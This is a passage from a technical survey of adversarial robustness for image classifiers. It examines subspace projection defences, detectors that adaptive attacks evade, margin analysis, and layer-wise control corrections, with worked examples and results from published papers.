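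In *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019) built a stronger detector of this kind and then attacked it. Their network rebuilds the image from its internal description of the predicted class. If an attack makes the network classify a 3 as an 8, the network rebuilds an 8, which should match the input poorly. They set the threshold to flag 5% of clean images. They tested a capsule network, whose units output vectors instead of single numbers, and two convolutional networks, one that rebuilds the image from the predicted class alone and one that uses all its features.

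They designed their new attack to change the network's answer while keeping the reconstruction error low. The table gives the undetected rate, the share of all attempts that fool the classifier and escape the detector. In each cell, the first number is for a standard attack that ignores the detector, and the second is for the attack that takes it into account. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, and SVHN photographs of house numbers.

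| Dataset | Capsule network | Convolutional, predicted class | Convolutional, all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0% → 37.9% | 0% → 87.7% | 0% → 70.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 51% → 75.5% | 24% → 86.0% | 34% → 90.0% |
| SVHN | 68% → 97.5% | 89% → 99.5% | 92% → 99.9% |

On MNIST the detector was perfect against the standard attack, but the new attack beat it in over a third of attempts on the best network. On SVHN the detector was weak even against the standard attack. Qin and colleagues attribute this weakness to the distance measure, because two colour photographs of the same thing can differ greatly pixel by pixel.

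With the second aim added, the success rate of attacks that had to produce one particular wrong answer on MNIST fell from 86% to 50.7% against the capsule network's classifier. Many of the images that escaped detection on the capsule network had also begun to look like the attacker's target class. A person might give the same "wrong" answer for such an image, and Qin and colleagues argue that a detector may then be right to accept it. The toy perturbation that turned one clean point into another is the extreme case. Qin and colleagues say that not all the undetected images were like this, but they don't give the proportion, so the rates in the table overstate the detector's failures by an unknown amount.

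### Unusual points inside the subspace

The indistinguishability argument covers only rules that use the residual. A defender can also look at where Py lies within the subspace, because clean data fill only part of it. If a component has a clean variance of 16, a coordinate of 4 is ordinary and a coordinate of 40 is not. The Mahalanobis distance D measures this by dividing each squared coordinate by its variance:

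D² = (v₁·y)²/λ₁ + … + (vᵣ·y)²/λᵣ

D² is the squared length of the whitened coordinates inside the subspace. The table uses the first three components of the earlier example, with variances 16, 4 and 1, and a clean point one standard deviation from the mean on each. If clean data are normally distributed, D² exceeds 7.81 for 5% of clean points, so the defender flags any point with a D² above 7.81.

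| Perturbation | Coordinates | D² | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 2, 1) | 3.00 | No |
| 3 along component 3 | (4, 2, 4) | 18.00 | Yes |
| 3 along component 1 | (7, 2, 1) | 5.06 | No |
| 0.5 along component 3 | (4, 2, 1.5) | 4.25 | No |

All three perturbations leave the residual unchanged. The distance detects the first because a coordinate of 4 is four standard deviations from the mean on the third component. A perturbation of the same length along the first component passes because clean data vary much more in that direction. If it pointed towards the mean, it would lower D² to 2.06. The small shift in the last row also passes, but it changes the classifier's answer if that answer depends on whether the third coordinate exceeds 1.2.

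This test also gets weaker as the subspace grows, at least against a change in a single component. With three components, a typical clean point has a D² of 3 and the 5% threshold is 7.81, so an attacker can shift a component whose clean coordinate is zero by about 2.2 standard deviations before reaching the threshold. With 331 components, the typical D² is 331 and the threshold is about 374, which allows a shift of about 6.6 standard deviations. Checking each coordinate separately would still allow a shift of about 3.8 standard deviations if the overall false-alarm rate is kept at 5%.

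*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) applies the distance to a network's hidden features. The defender computes the mean features of each class and scores an input by its distance to the nearest mean. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) still uses this detector as a baseline. The 2018 paper also tests an attacker that generates images from scratch to minimise the distance to a chosen class. The images looked like random noise, but the classifier still assigned them to that class. An extra pre-processing step helped the detector catch them.

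Adversarial images are not reliably less probable than clean ones. Carlini and Wagner tested a detector that estimates how densely clean training images surround an input's features. On CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial images had a higher estimated likelihood than the clean images they came from. The detector worked better on MNIST, where evading it raised the average ℓ2 length of the perturbation from 2.05 to 3.81, about the level at which people begin to notice it.

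*Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) also reports poor results. It applied the Mahalanobis distance to the features of networks that recognise faked images. On one network the AUROC was 51.5%, barely better than guessing. Genuine images that had only been JPEG-compressed were further from the average genuine image than the adversarial ones were.

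*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reverses the usual attack by making large changes to an image that leave the model's prediction the same. The Mahalanobis detector flagged every such image when the attacker didn't know about it. When the attacker also kept the feature distance low, the images evaded detection without weakening the attack. They evaded it just as often when the defender had fitted the detector on separate data, so the attacker needed to know only what kind of detector the defender used.

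## When does a smaller subspace make a classifier more robust?

Distance from the clean input is only a rough guide to robustness, because an attack succeeds only if it changes the classifier's prediction. For a linear classifier, we can calculate exactly how projection changes the perturbation an attacker needs. The result depends on which directions the classifier weights most heavily as well as on where the clean data lie.

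### The margin after projection

A linear classifier predicts the class of an input x from the sign of the score w·x, where w is a vector of d weights. A perturbation z changes the score by w·z. If z has ℓ2 norm at most ε, the largest change is ε‖w‖₂, which occurs when z has norm ε and points in the direction of w or directly opposite. Reversing the prediction requires a score change of |w·x|, so the margin, meaning the ℓ2 distance from x to the decision boundary, is |w·x|/‖w‖₂.

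With the defence in place, the score is w·P(x + z). Because P is a symmetric matrix, this equals (Pw)·(x + z). Projecting the input therefore has the same effect as replacing the weights w with Pw, and the margin becomes

|w·Px|/‖Pw‖₂

Projection widens the ℓ2 margin if it keeps a larger share of the score than of the length of w. When the clean data lie wholly in the subspace, Px = x and the score doesn't change, so the margin can't shrink because ‖Pw‖₂ can't exceed ‖w‖₂. When the data lie only partly in the subspace, the score may shrink by a larger proportion than the length of w, which narrows the margin. The score may even change sign, and the defended classifier then gives a different answer on the clean input.

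This margin applies to an adaptive attacker, who pushes along Pw. An oblivious attacker pushes along w, and the projection removes part of that perturbation, so it has to be longer by a further factor of ‖w‖₂/‖Pw‖₂. If projection leaves the score unchanged but halves the length of w, the true margin doubles, while the perturbation an oblivious attacker needs becomes four times as long. For a linear classifier with clean data in the subspace, a test with an oblivious attacker therefore measures the square of the real gain.

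Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, an attacker can change the score by at most ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The margin is therefore |w·x|/‖w‖₁ without the defence and |w·Px|/‖Pw‖₁ with it. The guarantee fails under this limit because projection can increase the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose the clean data lie on the line through the origin and (2, 1), and the classifier uses only the first coordinate, so w = (1, 0). Projection changes the weights to (0.8, 0.4). The clean point (2, 1) keeps its score of 2, but its ℓ∞ margin falls from 2 to 2/1.2, or 1.67, because the attacker can now use the second coordinate too. Its ℓ2 margin rises from 2 to 2.24. The possible increase in the sum of absolute weights is one reason to look for components with few non-zero entries, as Steunou and colleagues do with sparse PCA.

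### A random decision boundary

In their 2022 paper on self-healing networks, Chen and colleagues studied how much of w a projection usually removes when a linear classifier has a random boundary. They proved that the expected ratio of the undefended margin to the projected margin is at most √(r/d).

1. For a clean point in the subspace, the two margins are |w·x|/‖w‖₂ and |w·x|/‖Pw‖₂. Their ratio is ‖Pw‖₂/‖w‖₂, which is the same for every x, including the point closest to the boundary.
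2. If every direction of w is equally likely, the subspace contains on average a share r/d of its squared length, as it does for random noise. The squared ratio therefore averages r/d.
3. The square of an average is never more than the average of the squares. The average ratio is therefore at most √(r/d).

On MNIST, which has 784 dimensions, keeping 331 components gives a bound of 0.65, so projection would make the margin at least 1.54 times as wide on average. Keeping 10 components would make it at least 8.9 times as wide. A similar result holds for ℓ∞. If the weights are independent normal variables, entry i of Pw has an average absolute value proportional to √Pᵢᵢ, where Pᵢᵢ is the ith diagonal entry of P. The diagonal entries add up to r, so their square roots add up to at most √(rd), compared with d for the original weights. The average of ‖Pw‖₁ is therefore at most √(r/d) times the average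 of ‖w‖₁ for any r-dimensional subspace.

"Random" means that Chen and colleagues draw w from a normal distribution with no preferred direction, so the weights are unrelated to the data or the labels. Such a classifier would be right about half the time on two equally common classes. Projection would not improve the margin of a trained classifier whose weight lay entirely inside the subspace, but the gain would exceed √(d/r) if nearly all the weight lay outside it. Like Chen and colleagues' error bounds, the proof leaves out the lost signal, so it can't be used to tell whether r is too small. The result is best read as a baseline for comparison with real classifiers.

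### An example with four components

Suppose a dataset has four principal components with variances 16, 4, 1 and 0.25, and two equally common classes with means (2, 1, 0.2, 0.05) and (−2, −1, −0.2, −0.05). The classifier gives every component a weight of 1. If it keeps only the first r components, the first class's mean has a score equal to the sum of its first r coordinates, and the weight vector has length √r. The margin is the score divided by this length, so with r = 2 it is 3/√2, or 2.12. The last column of the table instead uses weights proportional to the first class's mean.

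| r | Explained variance | Margin, equal weights | Margin, weights proportional to class mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.3% | 2.00 | 2.000 |
| 2 | 94.1% | 2.12 | 2.236 |
| 3 | 98.8% | 1.85 | 2.245 |
| 4 | 100% | 1.63 | 2.246 |

With equal weights, the best subspace has two components, and its margin is 31% wider than the undefended one. The second component helps because the classes differ enough along it. A third would widen the margin only if the class mean's coordinate along it exceeded 3(√1.5 − 1), or about 0.67, but it is 0.2. It would add little to the score and give the attacker another direction in which the classifier is fully sensitive. A defender who kept 99% of the variance would choose r = 4, which has the narrowest margin of all.

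With weights proportional to the class mean, the margin never falls as r grows, because it equals the length of the class mean's projection, and adding coordinates can't shorten that. Both columns use the same data and subspaces, so the fall in margin in the first column comes entirely from the classifier's weight on weak directions. A defender who could choose the weights would have no reason to project, at least for the margin of the class mean.

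Weights proportional to the class mean also give the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each input to the class whose mean is closer. In *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), Tanay and Griffin found that strong regularisation (a penalty on large weights during training) brings a linear classifier close to the nearest-centroid solution and keeps adversarial examples to a minimum. With very weak regularisation, the classifier overfits the training data by tilting its boundary, and strong adversarial examples appear. In *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019), Kim, Seo and Jeon describe the tilt as running along directions in which the data have little variance, and conjecture that adversarial training (training on attacked inputs) removes it.

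### Predictive directions with little variance

Besides overfitting, a classifier may use weak directions because they contain real information about the labels. The four toy points from the start, once centred, are (4, 2), (2, 4), (−4, −2) and (−2, −4). If the label depends on whether the first coordinate is larger than the second, the weights (1, −1) classify all four correctly. Projection onto the first component keeps 90% of the variance but reduces every score to zero.

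Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that such information is common in real images and that nothing in ordinary training discourages a classifier from using it. They define a feature as any function of the input, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if it correlates positively with the correct label, written as +1 or −1. A useful feature is also robust if the correlation stays positive after an attacker changes the input to reduce it as much as the limit allows.

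In the four-component example, we can treat each principal component as a feature. Its correlation with the label is the class mean's coordinate divided by the standard deviation, which gives 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. An attacker with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 lowers these to 0.375, 0.25, −0.3 and −0.9. All four components are useful, but only the first two are robust. The last correlation falls the most because that component's standard deviation is only 0.5, so the attacker can shift it by a whole standard deviation.

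Ilyas and colleagues also analyse a model with two normally distributed classes, in which the most accurate linear classifier has weights Σ⁻¹μ, where μ is the class mean and Σ is the covariance within each class. The example uses variances for the whole dataset instead, but dividing each coordinate of the mean by its variance still gives weights in the same direction. These weights are (0.125, 0.25, 0.2, 0.2), so the fourth component gets more weight than the first, although the classes differ only a fortieth as much along the fourth.

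The next table shows how this classifier performs as the subspace grows. Robust accuracy is the accuracy under an adaptive attack with an ℓ2 limit of 1. If the classes are normal, the score towards the correct class has mean q and variance q − q², where q is the sum of μᵢ²/λᵢ over the components kept. The attack lowers this mean by ‖Pw‖₂.

| r | Margin of class mean | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
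|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 71.8% | 61.4% |
| 2 | 1.79 | 84.1% | 67.0% |
| 3 | 1.57 | 86.1% | 65.3% |
| 4 | 1.38 | 86.6% | 62.0% |

The margin of the class mean is widest at r = 1, but so many clean points are misclassified that robust accuracy is at its lowest. Robust accuracy peaks at r = 2. Moving from four components to two raises robust accuracy by 5 points, even against an attacker who knows the subspace, and lowers clean accuracy by 2.5 points. The nearest-centroid classifier reaches nearly the same robust accuracy, 66.6%, with no projection, but its clean accuracy is only 78.0%. In this example, projection is a reasonable way to correct a classifier trained for accuracy alone.

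Adversarial training makes a smoother version of the same correction. In the model of Ilyas and colleagues, it leaves the learned class mean alone and replaces each variance λᵢ with

λᵢ/2 + t + √(tλᵢ + λᵢ²/4)

where t increases with the strength of the attack. With t = 1, a variance of 16 becomes 17.9 and a variance of 0.25 becomes 1.64. The weight on the strongest direction falls by 11% and the weight on the weakest by 85%, whereas projection would set the latter to zero and leave the former alone.

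Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real networks use such features by training on images with wrong labels. They perturbed each training image slightly so that a standard network classified it as some other class, then gave it that class as its label. A picture that a person would see as a dog might be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10% accuracy, the new network reached 63.3% when the new labels were chosen at random, and 43.7% when they were switched by a fixed rule, so that the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong class. A network trained on the original data reached 95.3%. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also predict the labels of unperturbed images.

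This is strong evidence that predictive but fragile features exist. It does not show that they lie along the last principal components, because Ilyas and colleagues define features by their effect on the label and never measure their variance. Not every adversarial example uses these features. Ilyas and colleagues cite perturbations that fool one network but from which a new network learns nothing. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning weaknesses specific to one network's weights. A projection might remove a bug without reducing accuracy, but removing a predictive feature always reduces accuracy.

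Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, reached a similar conclusion from the geometry of trained networks. They looked for the directions in image space along which a network's decision boundary curves most, and projected images onto subspaces spanned by those directions. A fairly small number of these directions often preserved most of the network's accuracy, and the perturbations from several standard attacks were concentrated in the same subspaces. They concluded that discarding the vulnerable directions must reduce accuracy, and that the network stays vulnerable along any directions it still uses.

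They illustrated this trade-off by shrinking photographs and enlarging them again before classification. For AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, shrinking from 227 to 100 pixels a side lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 42% and clean accuracy from 57.8% to 48.1%. When they made the same perturbations ten times as long, still under 2% of the length of an image, the attacks succeeded 88% of the time. They took their directions from the network, not from PCA of the data, so their results don't rule out a principal subspace that discards much of the vulnerability and little of the accuracy. Whether such a subspace exists depends on how much the network relies on low-variance components.

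### Directions absent from the data

A network can also be sensitive to directions that contain no information, such as the pixels in the empty border of MNIST images. During training, the change to a weight is proportional to the input it multiplies, so a weight on a pixel that is always zero never changes. It keeps its random initial value, and an attacker can use it to change the network's output by brightening that pixel.

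Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, turn this observation into a theorem. They consider training data that lie in an r-dimensional subspace and a network with one hidden layer of m neurons, each of which outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise. Every update to a neuron's weights is a linear combination of training inputs, so it also lies in the subspace, and training never changes the component of the weights orthogonal to it.

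The frozen weights make the network sensitive. At a clean point where k of the m neurons are active, the gradient of the output (its rate of change as the input moves) has a component outside the subspace with a length of at least

√(k(d − r)/(2md))

with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−(d−r)/16) over the random initial weights. For MNIST images projected onto 32 components, with half the neurons active, this is 0.49. The bound increases as r falls, so the same network is more exposed when its data fill fewer dimensions.

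A steep gradient doesn't guarantee a successful attack, because neurons can switch on or off as the input changes. Melamed and colleagues therefore prove separately that a short perturbation outside the subspace reverses the network's classification. The perturbation has the same direction for every input and varies only in length. For a network with m hidden neurons, d input dimensions and an r-dimensional subspace, the proof needs d − r to be at least 32(m − 1)log(m²d). With 784 input dimensions and a 32-dimensional subspace, it covers only networks with at most three hidden neurons. Melamed and colleagues call this condition a limitation of their technique, and their experiments with larger networks show the same effect.

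One of these experiments used three-layer networks trained on MNIST images projected onto 32 components, and varied the size of the initial weights in the first layer. Smaller initial weights made the networks harder to attack with perturbations outside the subspace or in any direction, but had almost no effect on attacks inside the subspace. A penalty on large weights has a similar benefit, because it shrinks the frozen weights a little at every step while training on the data keeps restoring the others.

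Projection at test time completely removes the frozen weights' influence and loses no signal, since Qx = 0 for every clean point. These weights are also random in the sense that Chen and colleagues' theorem requires, although the weights inside the subspace are not. How often this happens in practice is less clear. On MNIST, the last 74 components have essentially no variance, so the theory applies to them almost exactly. On CIFAR-10, Melamed and colleagues find that 216 of 3,072 components hold 95% of the variance, but the remaining components also vary, and training can change the weights on them.

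### Training with noise in the discarded directions

To measure where real networks are sensitive, Li, Cheng and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss at each image and the share of its squared length that lies in the top principal components (*Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Controlling Gradient Leaking on Embedded Manifolds*, 2020). For small perturbations, the gradient plays the role of w in a linear classifier. Because the share is of squared length, the √(r/d) baseline becomes r/d.

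On CIFAR-10, the top 300 principal components contain 97% of the variance of the images, but they contained only 4.0% of the squared gradient for a DenseNet and 5.6% for a Wide-ResNet. A random direction would have 9.8% of its squared length in that subspace. With 800 components, the shares were 27% for the DenseNet and 35% for the Wide-ResNet, against 26% for a random direction. A random boundary therefore describes these networks fairly well with 800 components, but with 300 it understates how much of their sensitivity lies outside the subspace. If the DenseNet were linear and clean images lay exactly in the 300-dimensional subspace, projection would make its margins about five times as wide.

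The share also changed during training, peaking after the first pass through the data and then declining. Li and colleagues interpret this as the network learning large-scale features first and adding small-scale ones later because they improve accuracy.

Their defence changes the training images and leaves the test images unprojected. They flatten each training image by projecting it onto the top r components, then add random noise along the next ten, with ten times the clean data's standard deviation in those directions. Flattening removes the predictive information from the discarded directions, but Melamed and colleagues' theorem implies that this alone does not make the network insensitive to them. Adding noise discourages that sensitivity, because a network that responds to the noisy directions makes errors in training.

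The table gives the results for the DenseNet. The perturbation is the average ℓ2 length that a strong attack, applied directly to the trained network, needed to change its answer. TRADES is a well-known adversarial training method.

| Training data | Clean accuracy | Squared gradient in top 300 | Perturbation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.1% | 4.0% | 0.090 |
| Flattened, r = 800 | 93.0% | 24.4% | 0.160 |
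| Flattened, r = 800, with noise | 91.2% | 46.0% | 0.208 |
| Flattened, r = 300 | 88.3% | 71.3% | 0.256 |
| Flattened, r = 300, with noise | 83.5% | 94.2% | 0.308 |
| TRADES | 78.8% | 41.6% | 0.664 |

Flattening to 800 components gives the best trade-off, lengthening the perturbation needed to fool the classifier by 78% while lowering clean accuracy by 1 point. Adding noise is more useful at r = 800 than at r = 300. On the Wide-ResNet, adding it at r = 300 lowered accuracy by over 5 points and lengthened the perturbation by only 4%.

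Although the noise covered only ten directions, the gradient also shrank along other low-variance components. Li and colleagues suggest that a network that learns to ignore one fine pattern also ignores similar ones. The gradient's direction mattered as well as its length. At r = 800, the network trained with noise was harder to attack than the one trained without it, even though its gradient was longer.

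After training with noise at r = 300, 94% of the squared gradient is inside the subspace, so by the linear formula, projecting inputs onto it at test time would widen the margins by only about 3%. Projection onto those 300 components cannot remove perturbations inside the subspace, so the classifier remains sensitive to them. The TRADES classifier has less than half as much of its gradient in the subspace, and changing its prediction takes a perturbation more than twice as long, because TRADES also reduces sensitivity inside the subspace.

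Li and colleagues then combined flattening with a different loss function and attacked with an ℓ∞ limit of 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. With 300 components, robust accuracy rose from 25.6% to 43.9% against a 10-step attack and from 9.2% to 29.2% against a 50-step attack. With adversarial training and the same loss, accuracy fell only from 54.2% to 51.1% when the number of steps increased from 10 to 50. The flattened networks' accuracy was still falling quickly as the attack got stronger, so 29.2% probably overstates their robustness.

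They also compared eight networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The square root of the gradient's share in the top 400 components predicted the average perturbation length well, with an R² of 0.94. With 6,351 components, which hold 99% of the variance, R² was only 0.32. The sample is small, and two adversarially trained networks account for much of the range. The four ordinary networks had only 1.1% to 2.1% of their squared gradient in the top 400 components, which hold 90% of the image variance. But 400 directions are under 0.3% of the dimensions of a 224-by-224 colour image, so these networks' gradients still lie more in the leading components than a random boundary's would. Projection would therefore increase their robustness by a factor of less than √(d/r).

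### Intrinsic dimension and vulnerability

Recent work supports the link between vulnerability and the gap between d and the data's intrinsic dimension, the number of dimensions the data actually fill. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, proved that for two-layer networks a wider gap doesn't affect accuracy on clean data but makes the network easier to attack with perturbations that move inputs off the data's surface, under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, found in systematic experiments that adversarial examples become easier to construct as the input dimension grows. They leave open whether this is due to the geometry of the data or the architecture of the networks. If architecture is the main cause,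 removing input dimensions may help less than the linear theory suggests.

The dimension of a network's hidden representations may also affect robustness. *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (2025) links robust classification to representations whose dimension decreases from layer to layer. This decrease results from training rather than from a projection applied afterwards.

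Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured the dimension of the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with over 90% confidence. They sampled this set by repeatedly starting from random noise and adjusting it until the network was confident. They then computed the samples' participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², which counts the directions with substantial variance. (For variances λᵢ of 16, 4, 1 and 0.25, it is 1.65.) Real CIFAR-10 images of one class have a participation ratio of about 10. The images generated for a standard network had a ratio of about 3,060 out of 3,072, so images could vary in nearly any direction and still get a confident answer.

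Across 18 networks, robust accuracy was higher where this dimension was lower. Even the most robust networks had a dimension of about 250. The relationship is far from proportional, since a network with 43% robust accuracy had dimensions between about 1,400 and 3,000, depending on the class. Salvatore and colleagues argue that when a class fills so much of image space, every image of another class must be close to it.

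This correlation does not support projecting inputs. A network behind a projection onto 300 components ignores the other 2,772 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, so it can give a confident answer whatever noise they contain. The set of confidently classified inputs, which Salvatore and colleagues measure, would therefore remain very high-dimensional, and most of its members would still look like noise to a person. Yet for a linear classifier with clean data in the subspace, the same projection can widen the ℓ2 margin but never narrow it. The correlation comes from networks that differ mainly in their training, and a projection changes the dimension of the set of confidently classified inputs in a different way.

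## What happens when every layer of a network is projected?

A defender with access to a network's hidden states can project them as well as the input. In 2021, Chen and colleagues proposed moving each state only part of the way to the subspace. Once their theory includes the signal lost in projection, the same trade-off appears in the hidden layers as at the input.

### A correction at every layer

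Chen and colleagues treat a network as a system that changes over time, with one time step per layer. Control engineers would call an ordinary trained network open-loop, because its weights stay the same for every input. A closed-loop controller measures the current state and computes a correction from it, usually by comparing the state with a reference such as a planned flight path. A defender has no such reference because the clean input is unknown, so the method uses the state's distance from an embedding subspace, which the defender fits separately at each layer to clean hidden states.

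At each layer, the controller adds to the state x the correction u that minimises

½‖Q(x + u)‖² + (c/2)‖u‖²

The first term is half the squared distance from the subspace after the correction. The second penalises large corrections, and the constant c sets how heavily. The solution takes three steps:

1. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives Q(x + u) + cu = 0.
2. Multiplying by P removes every term that contains Q and leaves cPu = 0. If c is positive, u therefore has no part inside the subspace, so Qu = u.
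3. The equation is now Qx + (1 + c)u = 0, which gives u = −Qx/(1 + c).

The corrected state is Px + αQx, where α = c/(1 + c). The part inside the subspace, Px, stays the same, and the part outside, Qx, is multiplied by α. Setting c = 0 gives the full projection, c = 1 halves the outside part, and c = 9 keeps 90% of it.

### The error after t layers

The theorem concerns a network whose layers are orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a state without changing its length. An attacker adds z to the input x, and the controller corrects the state before each layer. After t layers, the squared distance between the corrected state and the state that the clean input would have produced with no correction is

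α²ᵗ‖Qz‖² + ‖Pz‖²

The proof follows the difference e between the two states:

1. Correction and layer together turn the perturbed state y into θ(P + αQ)y, where θ is the layer's matrix. The clean state x becomes θx.
2. If the clean state lies in the subspace, then Qx = 0 and (P + αQ)x = x. The difference therefore changes from e to θ(P + αQ)e.
3. The next layer's subspace is the current one after rotation by θ. Rotation preserves right angles, so whatever is outside the current subspace ends up outside the next one, and the two parts of the difference never mix.
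4. Each layer leaves the length of the inside part alone and multiplies that of the outside part by α. After t layers the lengths are ‖Pz‖ and αᵗ‖Qz‖, and Pythagoras' theorem gives the result.

With c = 1, five layers reduce the outside part to 1/32 of its length, or about 0.1% of its energy.

With c = 0, the correction at the input removes the outside part completely, leaving nothing for the later corrections to remove. In this model, fully projecting every layer therefore has the same effect as projecting the input alone. Any further benefit in a real network must come from something the model omits.

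Chen and colleagues tested perturbations designed to stay on the surface that the data occupy, and measured how much these changed the part of each state outside the subspace. The change was 0 at the input and 0.016, 0.044, 0.011 and 0.055 at the four later points they measured. In the linear model, all five numbers would be zero. They attribute the nonzero changes to imperfectly fitted subspaces and to layers that amplify small errors. These results are some evidence that a controller in the hidden layers can correct some errors that are undetectable at the input.

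The theorem also assumes that the controller minimises the cost at each layer separately. Most of the experiments used a stronger method, which solves for all the corrections jointly with an iterative algorithm based on Pontryagin's maximum principle, a standard result in control theory. The solver runs the network forwards, works backwards to find how each correction affects the cost at later layers, adjusts the corrections and repeats. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ limit of 2 on the 0-to-255 scale, accuracy under a 20-step attack was 4% with separate corrections and 50% with joint ones, although *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) points out that the attack was not adaptive.

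### Layers that are not rotations

If a layer stretches or shears the state, part of an error outside the subspace can move into the subspace. Suppose the subspace is the horizontal axis and a layer turns (a, b) into (a + b/2, b). The layer leaves the subspace in place but adds a horizontal part to any vertical error. With c = 1, the controller reduces a perturbation of (0, 1) to (0, ½), the layer turns this into (¼, ½), and the next correction gives (¼, ¼). No later correction can remove the horizontal ¼, because it now lies inside the subspace.

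For layers of this kind, the theorem gives an upper bound instead of an exact error:

‖θ̄ₜ‖² × [α²ᵗ‖Qz‖² + ‖Pz‖² + γ‖z‖²(γα²(1 − αᵗ⁻¹)² + 2(α − αᵗ))]

Here θ̄ₜ is the product of the first t layers, and ‖θ̄ₜ‖ is the largest factor by which they can stretch a vector. γ measures how far the layers are from a rotation. It is the largest value of (1 + κ²)‖I − θ̄ₛᵀθ̄ₛ‖ over all depths s up to t, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest stretch of θ̄ₛ. The extra terms disappear for rotations, where γ is zero, and when c = 0, since a full projection at the input leaves no error outside the subspace to leak.

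The bound quickly becomes loose as the layers depart from rotations. With c = 1, five layers and a perturbation entirely outside the subspace, the error would be 0.1% of ‖z‖² if the layers were rotations. If the layers up to any depth together stretch or shrink vectors by up to 10%, γ is 0.52 and the bound is 67% of ‖z‖². If they do so by up to 20%, the bound is 2.6 times ‖z‖². The undefended error can't exceed 1.44 times ‖z‖² in that case, so the bound no longer guarantees that the correction helps.

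### Restoring the lost signal

Chen and colleagues remark that the control works better as r falls, but this depends on setting Qx to zero in the second step of the proof. When r is small, the subspace leaves out a large part of the clean data, so the assumption fails where the predicted benefit is largest.

The assumption also implies that correcting an unperturbed input does no harm. But in their CIFAR-10 experiments, clean accuracy fell from 92% to 88%, which they attribute to subspaces that don't capture the data exactly. The main text gives the variance left out by the subspaces as 1% and an appendix gives it as 10%, so the actual amount is unclear.

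The following derivation is not in their papers. It keeps Qx but otherwise uses the same model, with orthogonal layers that map each subspace onto the next.

1. Each correction multiplies the outside part of the state by α. After t layers, and with the rotations undone, the perturbed state is (P + αᵗQ)(x + z).
2. Expanding this gives Px + Pz + αᵗQx + αᵗQz.
3. Subtracting the clean state, x = Px + Qx, leaves Pz + αᵗQz − (1 − αᵗ)Qx.
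4. The term Pz lies inside the subspace and the other two lie outside it, so the squared error is

‖Pz‖² + ‖αᵗQz − (1 − αᵗ)Qx‖²

This result reduces to the original theorem when Qx = 0, and to the error identity for a single projection, ‖Pz‖² + ‖Qx‖², when α = 0. As c goes to infinity, α approaches 1 and the error approaches ‖z‖², the error without a defence.

In the two-dimensional toy example, the clean point is (4, 2) and Qx is (1, −1). If the attacker adds (1, −1), a single correction with c = 1 moves the perturbed point from (5, 1) back to (4, 2), so the error is zero. Four more corrections, with the rotations undone, move the point towards (3, 3), and the error rises to 1.76. The theorem instead predicts that the error falls from 0.5 after one layer to 0.002 after five.

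The next table uses the five components from earlier, with clean variances 16, 4, 1, 0.25 and 0.04, and a perturbation with energy 0.5 in each. The first number in each cell is the theorem's prediction, and the second also counts the lost signal. Both are averages that assume the perturbation is uncorrelated with the clean data.

| r | c = 0, t = 1 or 5 | c = 1, t = 1 | c = 1, t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
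| 0 | 0.00 / 21.29 | 0.63 / 5.95 | 0.00 / 19.98 |
| 1 | 0.50 / 5.79 | 1.00 / 2.32 | 0.50 / 5.47 |
| 2 | 1.00 / 2.29 | 1.38 / 1.70 | 1.00 / 2.21 |
| 3 | 1.50 / 1.79 | 1.75 / 1.82 | 1.50 / 1.77 |
| 4 | 2.00 / 2.04 | 2.13 / 2.14 | 2.00 / 2.04 |
| 5 | 2.50 / 2.50 | 2.50 / 2.50 | 2.50 / 2.50 |

In every column, the theorem's prediction is lowest at r = 0, where the subspace contains only the data mean. With the lost signal included, the best r is 3 for a full projection, 2 for a single half-correction and 3 for five half-corrections. The theorem's prediction and the figure that includes the lost signal nearly agree at r = 4, where the subspace holds 99.8% of the variance. The theorem is therefore a fair guide for large subspaces, but a defender can't use it to decide how small to make one.

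### What the penalty c does

Chen and colleagues (2022) report that penalising large corrections helps when the subspace, or the curved surface that replaces it, is inaccurate, because the controller then adjusts the state only slightly. They list the role of the penalty coefficient c as a limitation of their work and write that the observation "is not theoretically justified". Chen and colleagues (2024) add that less accurate subspaces need a larger penalty.

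The extended formula gives a reason for this, at least in the linear case. Let L be the average lost signal and T the average energy of the perturbation outside the subspace. If the two are uncorrelated, the average squared error outside the subspace is

α²ᵗT + (1 − αᵗ)²L

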